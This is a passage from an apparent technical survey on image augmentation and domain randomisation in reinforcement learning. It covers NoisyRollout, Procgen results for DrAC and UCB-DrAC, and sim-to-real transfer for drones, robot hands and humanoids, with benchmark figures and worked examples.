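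*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) has the model write half of its answers after seeing the diagram with random noise added. It computes the advantages over both halves as one group, then updates the model as if it had written every answer from the clean diagram. This reverses the usual arrangement, used in DrQ, of acting on clean images and learning from altered ones.

Suppose four of six answers from the clean diagram are right, but only two of six from the noisy one. The group's average reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If noise made the model misread an angle, training makes that misreading less likely when the diagram is clear. If the model found an unusual route to the right answer because part of the diagram was illegible, training makes that route more likely. The average advantage is +0.33 for the clean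 answers and −0.33 for the noisy ones, so the model also learns to favour the answers it gives when it can see the diagram clearly.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,100 geometry problems. Its average accuracy on five other tests, four of visual mathematics and one of visual perception, was 53.3% before training, 57.2% after ordinary GRPO and 59.2% after NoisyRollout. Both methods used 12 answers per question. NoisyRollout's advantage over GRPO held in four runs with different random orderings of the data. The advantage was smaller, about 0.8 percentage points, for a larger model with 32 billion parameters. Making the model's answers more random without altering the images did not produce the same improvement.

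Their failed experiments show how narrow the useful range is:

- Cropping or rotating the diagrams removed information that the model needed. Whole groups of answers then earned nothing, and training collapsed.
- More noise helped up to a point. Slightly beyond the best level, accuracy on new geometry problems fell from 54.9% to 39.6%, and with a little more noise training diverged.
- Without a gradual reduction of the noise during training, accuracy on those problems was 43.9%, lower than with ordinary GRPO.
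- Updating the model on the same noisy diagram that it had answered from, which is closer to ordinary augmentation, brought no meaningful improvement.

The third failure resembles PPO's trouble with mirrored actions. The model would not have written some of its answers to noisy diagrams if it had seen clean ones, and this mismatch grows as its answers to clean diagrams improve.

The later *NoisyGRPO* (2025) also adds noise to the image before the model answers, and combines this with a statistical estimate of how good each answer is. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (Jerge, Pelczar and Downes, 2026) adds noise to the model's internal state rather than to the image, just before the model writes the first word of its answer. In two training runs, this raised average accuracy on the five tests from 51.9% to 52.8%, but a model with three billion parameters did not benefit.

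Jerge and colleagues also repeated the NoisyRollout experiment using fixed rules instead of a language model to mark the answers. NoisyRollout again beat ordinary GRPO, averaging 56.2% across the five tests against 52.0%. But most of the gain came from one test, WeMath, where accuracy was 15.2 points higher. The average gain on the other four was 1.4 points, and accuracy on new problems of the kind used in training did not improve. In Liu and colleagues' own evaluation, the gain on WeMath was only 2.2 points. Much of the 15.2-point gain may therefore reflect answers written in a form the rules could read, rather than better mathematics.

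Some of NoisyRollout's benefit probably comes from more varied answers, because noise in the internal state helped a little even though it cannot improve a model's visual perception. Image noise had a clear advantage on MathVerse, which depends heavily on reading diagrams. It added 3.5 points there in the repeated experiment, though that gain comes from a single training run.

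## Which image changes suit which video game?

The control tasks in the last two sections use a few familiar bodies in settings that differ mainly in appearance. Video games with automatically generated levels are a harder test because each new level also has a new layout. In the main benchmark of this kind, random crops worked best in most games where the player moves around the screen, while colour changes mostly worked best in games where the view follows the player.

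### CoinRun and the Procgen games

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game designed to measure overfitting. The player starts at the far left, must pass obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. An agent can therefore succeed by running right and ignoring the coin, a strategy that can fail if the coin is moved. Each level is determined by a number called a seed. There are about four billion seeds, so researchers can train on as many levels as they like and test on others from the same generator.

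Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps each, varying only the number of training levels. These are the percentages of levels solved with a deep convolutional network called IMPALA:

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
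| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The choice of network mattered as much as the number of training levels. An older, smaller network trained on 4,000 levels solved 78.4% of new ones, slightly fewer than IMPALA solved after training on 500. Agents needed far more training levels to generalise in mazes than in CoinRun. After training on 16,000 random mazes, they solved 99% of those mazes but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only when they trained on about 128,000.

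Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels with a form of *cutout*, which covers several rectangles of the picture with random colours. It improved performance on new levels, as did batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights, two standard remedies for overfitting. Using all three was only slightly better than using one, so they probably address much the same problem. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of them, though those agents trained for twice as long.

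CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, which *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the following year. All the games provide a 64 × 64 colour picture and accept the same 15 actions. The seed controls the layout, artwork, background and details such as when enemies appear. Agents usually train on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy version, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard version.

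In Procgen, agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many games, beyond a certain number of levels, adding more also raised the score on the training levels. Larger training sets are usually harder for an image classifier to fit, but a game agent can learn a skill on an easy level and use it on a difficult one.

### Why PPO cannot simply use altered images

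Altered images upset PPO's probability ratio much as mirrored actions do. RAD, which trains an ordinary algorithm on altered images, changes the picture in only one half of the ratio:

ρ = π_new(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s)

If a greyscale copy of a frame makes an agent in StarPilot, a space shooter, less likely to choose the recorded action, PPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities starts below 1 before any learning has taken place. The change in the picture can then trigger PPO's clipping, which is meant to limit changes in the policy.

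Dividing by π_old(a | f(s)) makes the ratio start at 1, but the agent still chose its actions for the original picture, so the mismatch is the same as with mirrored data. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) argue in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that both versions estimate PPO's objective incorrectly.

Without clipping, the first version measures, on average, how good the policy's choices for the altered picture would be, using the advantages from the original. That is a reasonable goal if the alteration is harmless, but PPO does use clipping, and without it large ratios make the estimate noisy.

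The size of the problem depends on how much the image change alters the policy. RAD did much worse than plain PPO in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot when it used greyscale or random convolution. On average, it beat plain PPO by a wide margin when it used the best image change for each game, often a crop.

### DrAC's two penalties

DrAC, Raileanu and colleagues' remedy, leaves the PPO objective alone and uses altered pictures only in two penalties:

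G_π = Σ π(a | s) · log( π(a | s) / π(a | f(s, ν)) )

G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s, ν)) )²

The first sum runs over the actions and is zero if the policy is the same for both pictures. The second penalty compares the two value estimates. The agent maximises

J_PPO − α · (G_π + G_V)

with α set to 0.1. Suppose there are only two actions, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the original picture but 0.5 and 0.5 for the altered one. The first penalty is 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19. If the value estimates are 1.2 and 1.0, the second is 0.04, and together they subtract 0.023 from the objective.

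Training treats the outputs for the original picture as fixed targets and adjusts only the outputs for the altered one. This keeps a confusing altered picture from directly pulling the original's outputs towards its own. SVEA's use of targets computed from unaltered pictures has a similar effect in Q-learning.

Both penalties helped. Raileanu and colleagues expressed each score on unseen levels as a percentage of PPO's in the same game, then averaged over the 16 games. DrAC scored 138% with both penalties, 127% with only the policy penalty and 115% with only the value penalty. RAD scored 131% with the same alterations, so it achieved most of DrAC's improvement over PPO despite the faulty ratio.

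### Choosing an augmentation during training

Trying eight image changes separately in every game takes eight training runs per game. UCB-DrAC instead treats the choice as a *bandit problem*, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Before each update, it picks the image change f with the highest value of

Q(f) + c · √( log t / N(f) )

Q(f) is the average score after the last ten updates that used f, N(f) is how often the program has used it, t is the number of updates so far, and c is 0.1. The second term favours changes that the program has seldom tried.

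Suppose that after 100 updates the program has used crops 60 times, with a recent average score of 5.00, and colour jitter ten times, with a recent average of 4.97. Adding the bonuses, 0.028 for crops and 0.068 for jitter, gives totals of 5.028 and 5.038, so the program tries jitter next. It averages only recent scores because the agent keeps improving, and averaging every score would make changes tried mostly at the beginning look worse than they are.

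In Dodgeball, UCB-DrAC soon settled on crops. In Ninja, it took 15 million of the 25 million steps to settle on colour jitter, because the eight changes had similar effects early on. Overall, UCB-DrAC reached 140% of PPO's score on unseen levels, about the same as DrAC with the best change for each game. DrAC had an unfair advantage in this comparison, because Raileanu and colleagues identified its best changes from results on the test levels, while UCB-DrAC used scores from the training levels.

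Switching randomly among the eight changes reached only 103%. Using crops in every game reached 133%, so crops alone provided most of the benefit.

### Which change won in which game

The table gives scores on unseen levels after training on 200 levels. For each game, RAD and DrAC both use the image change named in the table, which was the best of eight for DrAC. The second column is based on how *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the games.

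| Game | View centred on player | Best change | PPO | RAD | DrAC | UCB-DrAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaveFlyer | Yes | Rotation | 5.1 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| CoinRun | Yes | Random convolution | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Jumper | Yes | Random convolution | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Ninja | Yes | Colour jitter | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| BigFish | No | Crop | 4.0 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Chaser | No | Crop | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
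| Dodgeball | No | Crop | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| FruitBot | No | Crop | 26.7 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.3 |
| Heist | No | Crop | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Leaper | No | Crop | 4.9 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Maze | No | Crop | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Plunder | No | Crop | 5.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| StarPilot | No | Crop | 24.7 | 33.4 | 29.5 | 30.2 |
| BossFight | No | Flip | 7.7 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Climber | No | Colour jitter | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
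| Miner | No | Colour jitter | 8.5 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 9.7 |

(Raileanu and colleagues print PPO's Dodgeball score as 11.7. This is almost certainly a misprint for 1.7, since PPO scored only 4.2 on the training levels and their averages come out roughly right only with the lower figure.)

In Procgen, crops worked best in nine of the twelve games where the player moves around the screen, and in none of the four where the view stays centred on the player. In BigFish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, the same encounter can happen anywhere on the screen. A crop moves the whole scene by up to 12 pixels in each direction, so the agent learns to treat these encounters alike. The Procgen results fit the idea that crops help most when the same situation can appear in different parts of the screen, but shifts also helped in the control tasks, where the camera followed the body.

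Raileanu and colleagues warn that intuition can mislead, since Ninja and Jumper look similar but different image changes work best in each. Both of those changes alter the colours, though, which fits the broader pattern. Ma and colleagues point to how much a game's levels differ in appearance. Climber's backgrounds vary greatly, which favours colour changes, while Chaser's levels look much alike and differ mainly in difficulty.

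CaveFlyer is the only game where rotation worked best, probably because of the game's controls. The player steers a spaceship that turns left or right and flies forwards or backwards. If the whole picture turns by 90 degrees, the ship's nose turns too, so "forwards" is still the correct action. In Maze, where the actions are up, down, left and right, a rotated picture would need a different action. UCB-DrAC gained little of this advantage, although rotation also raised scores on the training levels.

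Flipping, the best image change for BossFight, is harder to justify. Flipping the picture without flipping the action breaks the game's symmetry, because a shot coming from the left now appears to come from the right. DrAC with flips scored slightly below PPO, so flipping was only the least harmful of the eight changes.

An image change that helps in one game can do serious damage in another. Kimin Lee's method, which uses random convolution in every game, beat PPO in CoinRun by 9.3 to 8.5 but scored only 8.8 in StarPilot, where PPO scored 24.7. Colours can also carry information. Heist's locks and keys come in matching colours, and Plunder's player must attack ships of the colour shown in the bottom left corner. A large crop can cut off that corner, but crops still performed best in Plunder, perhaps because most of them leave enough of it visible.

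Higher scores on new levels do not always mean a smaller generalisation gap. In Plunder, PPO scored 6.0 on the training levels and 5.0 on new ones, while DrAC scored 9.9 and 9.5, so most of the gain came from learning the game better. In Climber, DrAC raised both scores by about the same amount, so the gap did not change. In Maze, DrAC halved the gap, but partly by lowering the training score from 9.1 to 8.3.

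Raileanu and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of training images with those of another game and measured how much the policy changed. The difference, which is zero for identical policies, was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. The policies trained with augmentation, RAD and UCB-DrAC, were therefore less sensitive to the background but still far from invariant to it.

### Mixing pictures, and when to augment

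Mixreg blends two observations and their value targets in the same proportions. If one picture has a value target of 2 and another a target of 8, a blend with three quarters of the first gets a target of 3.5. The blended picture shows a situation that could never occur in the game. Training on it is meant to make the network's outputs change gradually between familiar pictures, not to teach the agent to ignore anything.

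*Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) tested the method mainly on six games with large generalization gaps. In Raileanu and colleagues' comparison across all 16 games, it reached 115% of PPO's score on unseen levels, well below cropping. In the scores Ma and colleagues collected, it did well in StarPilot (32.4) but fell below PPO in Maze (5.2). The Maze result may be partly because an average of two mazes has no clear path through it.

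The best time to augment depends on the purpose. Image shifts that stabilise a critic matter most early in training, as the control experiments showed. An invariance needed only on new levels can be learned later, and learning it early may interfere with learning the game. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that an agent can forget such an invariance as its training data change. Their method first trains the agent on the training levels, using whichever augmentation helps there, or none. It then trains the finished agent to respond the same way to original and altered images, which requires no new experience.

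### Augmentation or more levels?

An altered picture of a level contains the same jumps and enemies, while a new level can require a new sequence of actions. In CoinRun, doubling the training levels from 500 to 1,000 raised the share of new levels solved from 80% to 85%. In Procgen's version, where the coin is worth 10 points, the augmentation method DrAC raised the score from 8.5 to 8.8, which corresponds to a rise from 85% to 88%. The comparison is rough because the game version, training time and number of levels differ, but augmentation appears to help less than doubling the number of levels.

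Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit that includes both routes:

gap ≤ √( 2D² · I / |L| )

|L| is the number of training levels, D depends on the range of possible returns, and I measures how much the policy's internal code reveals about which level the agent is playing. Four times as many levels halve the limit if I stays the same. Augmentation might be expected to work by reducing I, since it hides details that identify a level. When Garcin and colleagues measured it, however, I barely changed, even though scores improved on both training and new levels.

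Generating more levels in Procgen takes very little effort, and the limit of 200 exists only to make the test hard. Augmentation is more useful where new environments are hard to build. It can also be combined with *prioritised level replay*, which chooses training levels according to how much the agent can still learn from them. Prioritised level replay alone reached 128% of PPO's score on unseen levels, and adding the augmentation method UCB-DrAC raised this to 176%.

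### Procgen results since 2025

Garcin and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that augmentation still helps. Using it to train the policy's encoder improved PPO and two stronger related algorithms, PPG and DCPG. None of the three other training objectives they tried improved all three algorithms. Predicting what happens next, for example, helped only PPG and DCPG, and grouping situations by their value generally made results worse.

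Trumpp and colleagues changed the network instead of the images. Their version of IMPALA averages each feature over the whole picture before choosing an action, so an object's position matters less. The largest version has 35% fewer parameters than IMPALA and scored 17% higher on unseen levels. The gains were greatest in games where the view is not centred on the player, which are also the games where cropping helps. Averaging may therefore give the network some of what it would otherwise learn from cropped images, but Trumpp and colleagues did not test the two together.

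Other recent papers also leave augmentation out of their comparisons. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with PPO and with DAAC, which separates the policy and value networks. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents on episodes generated by a world model, which learns from recordings of 200 levels per game. These episodes could in principle contain new situations as well as new appearances. Augmentation remains useful, but these papers cannot show whether the best current methods need it.

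Some of the percentage gains also look less impressive next to random play. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) found that an agent choosing actions at random scored 3.15 on unseen Heist levels. PPO's 2.4 in the table above is lower, so DrAC's 67% improvement in Heist raised the score from no better than chance to slightly better. The two sets of scores come from different levels, but DrAC's lead over random play is small either way.

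How an agent chooses its actions during testing can matter even more. Keshari's PPO agents scored 5.93 on unseen Miner levels when they sampled actions from their policies. When the same agents always took their most probable action, they scored 0.60, about half the random-play score of 1.17.

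## Does randomising a simulator's appearance prepare a robot for the real world?

A Procgen agent trained on 200 levels is tested on levels from the same generator. A robot trained in simulation faces a harder test, because no simulator reproduces the real world exactly. Training on the real robot would avoid the problem, but reinforcement learning can need millions of attempts, and many of them would damage the hardware. With domain randomisation, the designer instead varies the simulator so much that the real world may look like one more variation. For networks that interpret camera images, tests on real pictures show that randomisation can make an otherwise useless network accurate. For whole robots, most of the evidence on randomising appearance comes from tests in simulation.

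### Training on many simulators at once

Let m stand for one complete setting of the simulator, including its textures, lights, camera position, masses and friction. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) writes the objective as finding the policy π that maximises

E[ J(π, m) ], with m drawn at random from p

Here J(π, m) is the policy's expected total discounted reward in simulator m, and p is the distribution the designer chose. Suppose bright and dim lighting are equally likely. A policy that scores 90 in bright light and 10 in dim light averages 50, so it ranks below a policy that scores 70 in both.

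This formula does not include the real world. Randomising appearance is expected to help with transfer because it stops irrelevant details from being useful. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) treats a picture as a function of two independent random quantities, such as an object's position and its texture. If the correct answer depends only on the position, training favours a network that ignores the texture. This fails if the texture matters, as colour did in the earlier example of the red and green doors.

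A simulator also keeps each altered picture consistent. If a lamp moves to the left, the shadow of a cup moves to the right and the highlight on the cup moves too, whereas a colour filter on a stored image leaves both in place. If the camera moves, nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones, and part of the table appears from behind the cup. Randomly shifting a stored image moves everything equally and cannot reveal the table behind the cup. The robot also learns by acting under the new appearance, as in the earlier example of the recoloured walls.

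### A drone that had never seen a real picture

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to fly along corridors with one colour camera, using no real images in training. They built 12 simulated hallways, used nine for training, and randomised the wall textures, lights and furniture. The drone chose among 1,681 directions in a 41 × 41 grid over the camera image. Since a simulator can return to an earlier state, the program could try every direction from the same spot and record how close each one brought the drone to an obstacle.

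The real drone flew an average of 27.3 metres between collisions in one university building and 13.7 metres in another, which had narrower corridors and glossy walls. Using a network trained only to recognise free space within a metre of the drone, it averaged 12.5 and 7.6 metres. Both networks had trained on randomised images, so the comparison shows the value of reinforcement learning rather than of randomisation. The drone could also fly up a staircase, although there were none in its training, but it crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it.

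To test randomisation itself, Sadeghi and Levine trained networks in simulation to mark free space in images of hallways, then tested them on 620 real pictures. Networks trained with random textures and lighting did much better than those trained with fixed ones in the same nine simulated hallways. They also did better than networks trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the buildings in the test pictures. The scan had much less variety of layout, which may explain part of its poor results, but its realism evidently did not make up for the lack of variety.

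### An object detector trained on checkerboards

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, covered every surface in their simulator with a random plain colour, gradient or checker pattern, without trying to make it look realistic. They also varied the lights, the camera and the other objects on the table. They trained an object detector, not an agent, to estimate where a given object was from a single picture. Ordinary motion-planning software then moved the robot's arm.

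On real pictures the detector was accurate to about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. The robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables. The detector had learned the object's shape and size but not its colour, so randomising colours removed no information necessary for detection.

Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the randomisation and measured the errors on real pictures:

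- With fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures, accuracy fell significantly.
- Without other objects on the table during training, the error in cluttered scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.
- With a fixed camera position, the error for an object alone on the table rose from 1.3 to 2.0 cm.
- Removing random pixel noise made almost no difference.

As with random convolution in the control tasks, new colours did not teach the network to ignore new objects.

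### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. One network estimated the block's position and orientation from three camera images. The policy, a separate network, received those estimates and the fingertip positions but no images, so random textures and lights could affect only the first network.

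The best-known experiment with this hand tested policies trained with different groups of randomisations left out. The researchers ran each policy ten times on the real hand. With everything randomised, the hand reached a median of 13 orientations in a row before it dropped the block or ran out of time. The median was 2 without random physics, such as varying masses and friction, and also 2 without simulated faults, such as delays and slack in the motors. With no randomisation, it was 0. These figures are good evidence for randomising physics, but they do not measure the effect of randomising appearance, because the researchers used motion capture to locate the block.

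With cameras in place of motion capture, the median was 11.5, so using a vision network trained entirely on simulated images reduced the hand's performance only slightly. However, the policy had to be trained to tolerate that network's errors. When Andrychowicz and colleagues trained it without noise in its inputs, the median with cameras fell to 3.5.

A year later OpenAI used the same type of hand for a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, report what happened to the vision network when they did not randomise the pictures:

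| Training pictures | Orientation error, simulation | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulation | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 6.5° | 7.8° | 2.6 mm | 6.5 mm |
| Not randomised | 4.0° | 128.8° | 3.0 mm | 69.4 mm |

Guessing an orientation at random gives an average error of about 126°, so the second network had learned nothing about orientation that it could use on real pictures. Its simulated results did not show this, because its orientation error in simulation was lower than the first network's.

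### Widening the ranges automatically

In 2018 the team chose the ranges by hand, which took months of adjusting the simulator and testing on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this with *automatic domain randomisation*, which starts from a single simulated environment and widens each range as the network improves.

Suppose friction varies between 0.9 and 1.1 times its measured value. The program sometimes fixes friction at one end of the range, say 1.1, draws all the other settings at random, and counts how many goals the policy reaches. Once it has enough results, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end of the range outwards, perhaps to 1.12. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves that end back in. The program adjusts every other range in the same way, including those for lighting and materials when it is training a vision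 network.

The team measured the overall breadth of the ranges by averaging the logarithms of their widths. An increase of 0.69 means that the ranges are typically twice as wide. The table shows results for turning a block, where an attempt ended after 50 successes at most:

| Training | Breadth | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real | Median successes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
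| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The first and fourth rows give the fairest comparison, because those two policies trained for the same time with the same settings. They performed about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the policy with automatic ranges did five times as well. The last policy also had far more training, so its wider ranges do not explain all of its lead.

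Ordinary software worked out how to solve the Rubik's cube, and the hand had to carry out the moves. The best policy completed a full sequence of 43 turns and flips in two of ten attempts, and at least half of it in six. This policy needed a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When cameras supplied that information too, the hand never completed the sequence and got halfway in two attempts.

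Wider randomisation ranges also helped the vision network. With the widest ranges, its average error in estimating the cube's orientation was 15.8° in simulation but 7.5° on real pictures, so real pictures were easier for it than typical training pictures.

### When should a policy transfer?

Chen, Hu and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the method in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). They assume that one of the simulators matches reality exactly, that nobody knows which one, and that training finds the policy with the highest average value across all the simulators. They derive an upper limit on the *sim-to-real gap*, which is how much less reward that policy earns in reality than the best possible policy would.

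The core of the proof assumes M equally likely simulators and some policy, however complicated, that loses at most C compared with the optimum in each of them. Training finds the policy with the highest average value, so that policy's average loss is also at most C, and its losses across all M simulators total at most MC. Because no loss can be negative, its loss in any single simulator, including the one that matches reality, is also at most MC.

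A policy often needs memory to achieve a small C. Suppose a robot has to push a box 100 times. The box is either light and needs gentle pushes, or heavy and needs hard ones, but it looks the same either way. A correct push earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. A policy without memory can score at most 50 on average, but one with memory can start with a gentle push and switch to hard pushes if that fails, so it loses at most 1 point however many pushes follow.

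Chen and colleagues prove the general version for tasks in which the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited time. With a finite number of simulators, the gap grows no faster than about the square root of the episode's length, so the loss per step shrinks in longer episodes. If every pair of simulators differs detectably in at least one situation, the gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of the length. For an agent without memory, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the length, as it does with the boxes.

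OpenAI's experiments fit this account. In 2018, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 orientations on the real hand, while two versions without memory reached 3.5 and 3, though on different days. All three did equally well in a simulator without randomisation, where there was no variation to adapt to. In 10,000 simulated trials with the Rubik's cube, the time the policy needed to flip the cube eventually fell by 1.6 seconds from its first flip, to about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed again and then recovered.

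A policy needs less memory to handle changes in appearance. New wallpaper does not change how hard the robot should push, so one policy can be optimal under every wallpaper, which makes C zero. The theorem assumes that one of the simulators matches reality, but no renderer produces exactly what a real camera records. The network therefore still has to generalise a little beyond its training pictures, and the theorem does not cover this.

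### The cost of ranges that are too wide

When settings such as friction vary continuously, the chance of drawing the real value exactly is zero. Chen and colleagues then need simulators close to reality to behave much like it, and the limit becomes

gap ≤ C/ν + L · ε

where ν is the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance ε of reality, and L is how fast the policy's value changes with distance. If a designer doubles the ranges of ten independent settings, ν falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, and the first term grows accordingly. This is a worst case, and OpenAI's results went the other way. A likely reason is that narrow ranges may leave reality out altogether, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. The policy from 2018 averaged 18.8 successes on the hand it was designed for but only 4.0 when OpenAI ran it again in 2019, after modifying the hand.

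Randomisation makes training take much longer. In 2018 the hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block without randomisation, and about 100 years to reach the same level with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that the policy spent most of this time becoming robust to different physics. Akkaya and colleagues later trained policies from scratch with randomisation ranges fixed at four widths, and training took longer with wider ranges. A policy trained with gradually widening ranges learned faster than all four.

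Wide ranges can also make a policy overcautious. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for crossing a dry floor quickly, −20 for crossing an icy floor quickly, and 6 for crossing either floor slowly. If a tenth of the simulated floors are icy, crossing quickly earns 7 on average, which is better than crossing slowly. If three tenths are icy, crossing quickly earns only 1 on average, so the robot learns to walk slowly everywhere and gives up 4 points on every real floor that is dry. A robot that can test the floor with its first step and remember the result avoids most of this loss.

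Recent papers still widen the range of randomisation gradually. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) does this for the noise, delays and physical properties in a simulated task where a robot hand turns a cube. *AnyViewDex* (2026), which trains robot hands to grasp using colour images, increases the variation in physics over 50 levels of difficulty.

### Walking with a realistic model of camera faults

Many recent systems divide the learning between two policies. A *teacher* learns by reinforcement learning, using information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact shape of the ground. A *student* then learns to choose the teacher's actions from camera images. The student controls the simulated robot while it learns, so it also learns what to do after its own mistakes. Since the teacher does not use the images, randomising them cannot change the actions the student copies. SVEA has the same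 advantage because it computes its learning targets from unaugmented images.

In *Now You See That*, Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a humanoid to walk using a depth camera, which measures distance instead of colour. Textures and colours hardly affect such a policy, but errors in the camera's measurements do. A stereo depth camera compares the views from two lenses and leaves holes where it cannot match them, typically beside the edges of objects. Adding the same kind of random noise to every pixel does not produce these holes.

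The simulator therefore renders the scene from both lenses. For each pixel in the left view, it works out where the same point should appear in the right view and compares the two distances. Suppose the left lens sees the edge of a step 1 metre away, but at the matching place the right lens sees the ground behind it at 1.5 metres. The difference is more than the permitted 5% to 20%, so the simulator leaves a hole. It then adds noise that grows with distance d:

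typical error = |c₀ + c₁d + c₂d²|

It draws each of the three constants at random between −0.03 and 0.03. If all three are 0.03, the typical error is about 5 cm at half a metre and 21 cm at 2 metres. It also simulates lens distortion, patches of interference, dead pixels, calibration errors of up to 10%, and a delay of two to four frames.

The real robot succeeded in 88 of 90 trials on stairs, platforms and gaps, with no training outside the simulator. Both failures happened while it was walking down outdoor stairs, where each step partly hides the next.

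Sun and colleagues compared their camera model with simpler ones in simulation. They trained another network, a CycleGAN, to make simulated depth images look like those from the real robot, and used its output only for testing. The average success rates were:

| Depth images in training | Success |
|---|---|
| Slight uniform noise and missing pixels | 43.0% |
| Distance-dependent noise only | 58.0% |
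| Standard randomisation | 62.0% |
| Full camera model | 98.9% |

Removing only the stereo holes from the full model lowered success to 90.4%, the largest loss from removing any one part. The result depends on how well the CycleGAN imitates a real camera, and the real trials tested only the full model. Still, the 37-point gap between standard randomisation and the full model suggests that random changes help much more when they resemble the faults a robot will meet.

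### Opening doors with a colour camera

In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to open doors and walk through them using a colour camera. They varied the doors' size, handles, latches and resistance. They also varied the materials on every surface and the camera's position, and lit the scenes with 5,233 images of different surroundings.

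The robot succeeded 83% of the time on real doors it had not seen in training. Experts controlling the same robot through a virtual-reality headset succeeded 80% of the time, and beginners 60%. The robot was 23% to 32% faster than these operators.

To measure the effect of appearance, the team trained policies with different amounts of visual variation and tried each of them 120 times on every type of door. These trials were apparently in simulation, with materials that the policies had not seen:

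| Appearance in training | Random lighting | Push, lever handle | Pull, lever handle | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | No | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Random solid colours | Yes | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| A tenth of the materials | Yes | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All materials | No | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| All materials | Yes | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Using a tenth of the materials gave most of the benefit, while removing the random lighting lowered scores by as much as 25 points. The comparison in the first row slightly disadvantages the policy trained on grey doors, because the test doors varied in the same ways as the doors used to train the other policies.

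Acting under randomised images also taught the robot to stand where it could keep the door handle in view, which no teacher had shown it. After copying the teacher, which is always given the handle's position, the student succeeded on only 50% to 70% of simulated doors. Xue and colleagues then trained it further with GRPO, mainly rewarding it for getting through the door. It learned the new behaviour during this training, and its success rate rose to between 81% and 86%.

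*VLK* (2026), which trains a humanoid in digital reconstructions of real rooms, reports a similar pattern. In simulated walking tests with changing light and camera positions, the robot succeeded 41% of the time without visual randomisation and 90% with it. Randomising lighting alone raised success to 87%, while randomising camera positions alone raised it only to 48%. Lighting mattered a good deal for both humanoids, although neither experiment repeated the comparison on the real robot. *GeoLoco* (2026), whose humanoid walks using colour images, also randomises lighting, along with shadow directions and ground materials, so that the robot will rely on the shape of the terrain.

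### Realistic rendering and generated images

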